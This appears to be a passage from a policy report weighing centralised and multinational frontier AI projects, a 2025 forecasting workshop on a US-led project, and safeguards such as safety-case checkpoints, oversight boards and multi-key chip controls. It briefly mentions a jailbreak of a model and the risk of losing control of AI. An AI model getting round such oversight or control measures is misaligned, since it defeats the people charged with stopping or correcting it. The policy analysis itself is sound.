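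The 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 gave these countries a stronger reason to want their own supplier than they had when the proposal appeared. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also identifies a commercial opportunity, because valuable industries need AI they can control and rely on. But customers have been slow to adopt the existing alternatives. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France.

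They suggest starting with four laboratories and existing open models instead of spending $2 billion on a new one. This is a sensible way to begin, but a company that adapts other developers' models isn't yet at the frontier, and catching up would take far more money. Belfield mentions reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, which is less than a fifth of what the four American companies plan to invest in 2026 alone.

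Governments would also have to decide how much to interfere. Tan and colleagues want managers to follow customers' needs rather than political favour, but giving managers more freedom leaves the public with less control. Member states may also argue over jobs and locations. Aid to Airbus led to a trade dispute between the United States and Europe that lasted from 2004 to 2021.

The European Union's planned Frontier AI Initiative would give up public control more deliberately. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* supports handing the companies the initiative creates to private investors once "private capital can take over". The public would carry the early risk and lose its influence just as a company became powerful. The Airbus proposal is at a much earlier stage. In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* described it as an idea that a team was still developing with partners.

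### A single state project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US National Project in which the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and consider such a project unacceptably dangerous.

The government could start a government-run frontier AI project by buying the developers, by reserving the largest clusters under the Defense Production Act, or by persuading Congress to ban private companies from training frontier models. Taxpayers would pay in each case. Anthropic alone is worth about $1.5 trillion, nearly 12 years of spending on a new Apollo programme. A ban would cost less than buying the developers, but the government would still have to hire their researchers, and many might resign or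 go abroad.

The president and a few senior officials would have the final say. If they misjudged a model's safety, no independent American developer would be working on a different approach.

| | Who writes the requirements? | Who checks them? | Who can stop the work? | Who keeps the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | Mainly the developer, with conditions from officials | The developer and government testers | The developer, or officials for as long as the courts allow | The developer |
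| Small equity stake | The developer | The developer and government testers | The developer's managers and controlling shareholders | The developer, with some profits for the public |
| Consortium | The government and the companies | The government, with companies checking one another | The government | The government, and probably the companies |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | The project's testers and allied experts | The US government, though allies can withdraw | The United States first, then its partners |
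| Airbus-style developer | The joint company and its national members | The company and its members' regulators | The company's board, for its own models only | The joint company and its national members |
| Single state project | The government | The government's own staff | The president, and a board if Congress creates one | The government |

### The forecasting workshop

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the results of a 2025 workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, held to estimate how likely a US-led project was. The institute invited 26 people, and 11 took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' backgrounds included the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and a Department of Energy laboratory.

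The workshop lasted three hours. Participants first wrote down their own estimates and reasons, then read one another's. They looked at how Americans had developed 35 earlier technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged.

The question was about AIR-10, the organisers' name for an AI system that makes leading researchers ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs. In principle, judges could test this by comparing one week of work by teams using the system with ten weeks by teams without it. The organisers asked participants to assume that someone in the United States would build the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. A project counted as US-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit.

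On average, participants put the chance of a US-led project at 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also divided their estimates among five types of project.

| Type of project | Average estimate | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | Companies are rivals |
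| Contract with one company | 9% | Companies already want to build the system | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A disaster could force quick action | The public and the industry would resist |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build it |

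The 4% for nationalisation covers only a project that moves from a private laboratory to a government one before it finishes. If the government took over a company before the project began, the project would count as a government laboratory's. Participants also gave a 46% chance that a defence or intelligence agency would control a US-led project.

Participants were very unsure of these numbers. Each gave a range they were 90% confident would include a perfectly informed forecaster's answer, and the average range was 11% to 61%. The historical record was mixed, with the government having led 78% of very expensive projects but only 23% of notable AI developments. Most participants raised their estimates after seeing this record, but their final answers stayed close to their first ones.

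Laye read the workshop as evidence against a new Manhattan Project, but a 34% chance is too high to rule one out.

Since the workshop, the US government has intervened more than some participants expected. Three thought politics ruled out legal compulsion, but within about a year Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it. The Commerce Department then forced two models off the market. Neither action would count as a US-led project. The organisers gave the example of a president who could stop a company's training run but let it finish, and even that wouldn't count because the government wouldn't acquire the finished model.

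Other changes have made a US-led project harder. Developers have become much more expensive to buy, and they need government money less. Anthropic also plans to have AI build better AI, so a private company is already working towards something like the system in the forecast. Four participants had warned that the government might move too slowly if such a system arrived within a few years. Strong government influence therefore looks more likely than in 2025, but a project meeting the workshop's strict definition may well be less likely.

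### What centralisation gains and loses

A single project could stop American developers from racing one another. Suppose five companies each want to spend three more months testing a model, but each expects to lose customers if it waits alone. A single project could spend the three months testing. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it could also apply one set of rules for pausing without worrying about a less careful competitor. But a law requiring all five companies to wait would achieve much the same while leaving them independent.

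The race with other countries would continue, and could get worse. A foreign government that saw the United States gather its best researchers in one secret project would have good reason to start its own. If the American project were six months ahead, its leaders could spend that time on safety, but they would have to trust their estimate of the lead and be willing to give it up.

Barnett and Scher rate two risks as high under a national project and medium under light regulation: war, and a lasting authoritarian regime or another irreversible harmful outcome. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. Only the risk of misuse is lower under a national project, at low rather than high, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. These are the judgments of two researchers who oppose both approaches, but they are a useful warning against treating centralisation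 as a general safety measure.

The case for centralisation is stronger on security. Guards can protect one site more easily than a dozen companies. The government could also vet staff, ban personal devices and keep the most sensitive work in sealed rooms. Belfield doubts that companies would adopt such rules by themselves, since the rules would drive away employees and slow research. But a spy inside the only project could steal everything. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

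A single project would also remove people who can show that the government is wrong. Researchers at Amazon, not government testers, found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic's comparison with competitors' models then cast doubt on how much it mattered. A secret state project would have no outside company to find the flaw and no competing model to help judge how serious it was. Belfield notes that secrecy also contributed to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out not to exist.

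The most serious danger is political abuse. A president who wants to spy on opponents or steal an election now needs help from many officials, some of whom may refuse or talk to the press. If obedient AI systems could do those officials' work, much of that protection would disappear. A private monopoly would be dangerous too, but no company commands the army or the police. A consortium or an allied project would preserve some checks, because its members could leave and take their staff, money or chips with them.

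### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out detailed safeguards for a centralised project without taking a position on whether the United States should start one. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed list. Any technical employee could immediately halt a training run, as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

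Congress would create a civilian board of experts on catastrophic AI risk and give it legal power over the most important technical decisions. Before moving past any of four checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that going ahead was acceptably safe:

1. Before the main phase of training.
2. After that phase and before further training.
3. Before the project's own staff use the model.
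4. Before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two could block approval. One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a separate team of auditors would look for gaps in the safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause.

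It is much less clear who could enforce the rules against a president who didn't want to pause. The president would appoint the board and control the guards, the computers and most of the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on two nuclear bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Board inspects nuclear weapons plants, but the Department of Energy can reject its recommendations. The Commission can shut down a power station, but it mostly regulates companies, not the government that appoints it.

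Such oversight can also be fragile, because presidents can dismiss the officials responsible for it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. That June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general to audit the AI project, but that official could be dismissed too. Congress could try to protect the auditor and the board from dismissal, though the courts might not allow it.

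Congress's power over money is more dependable. It could pay for one training run at a time and refuse to fund the next until the board had approved it. Courts could also enforce the board's decisions, but a training run might finish before a judge had seen the classified evidence. Whistleblowers could alert Congress sooner. Current law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but they may struggle to prove such a danger when experts disagree about AI risks. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely.

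Belfield describes a technical safeguard that would depend less on the president's cooperation. AI chips could require cryptographic approval from several parties before starting a large training run. The president, a committee of Congress and an allied government might each hold a key, and any of them could block the run by withholding it. Engineers would need years to build this into chips without making them slower or less secure. Even then, a government with the chips in its own buildings might eventually bypass the safeguard.
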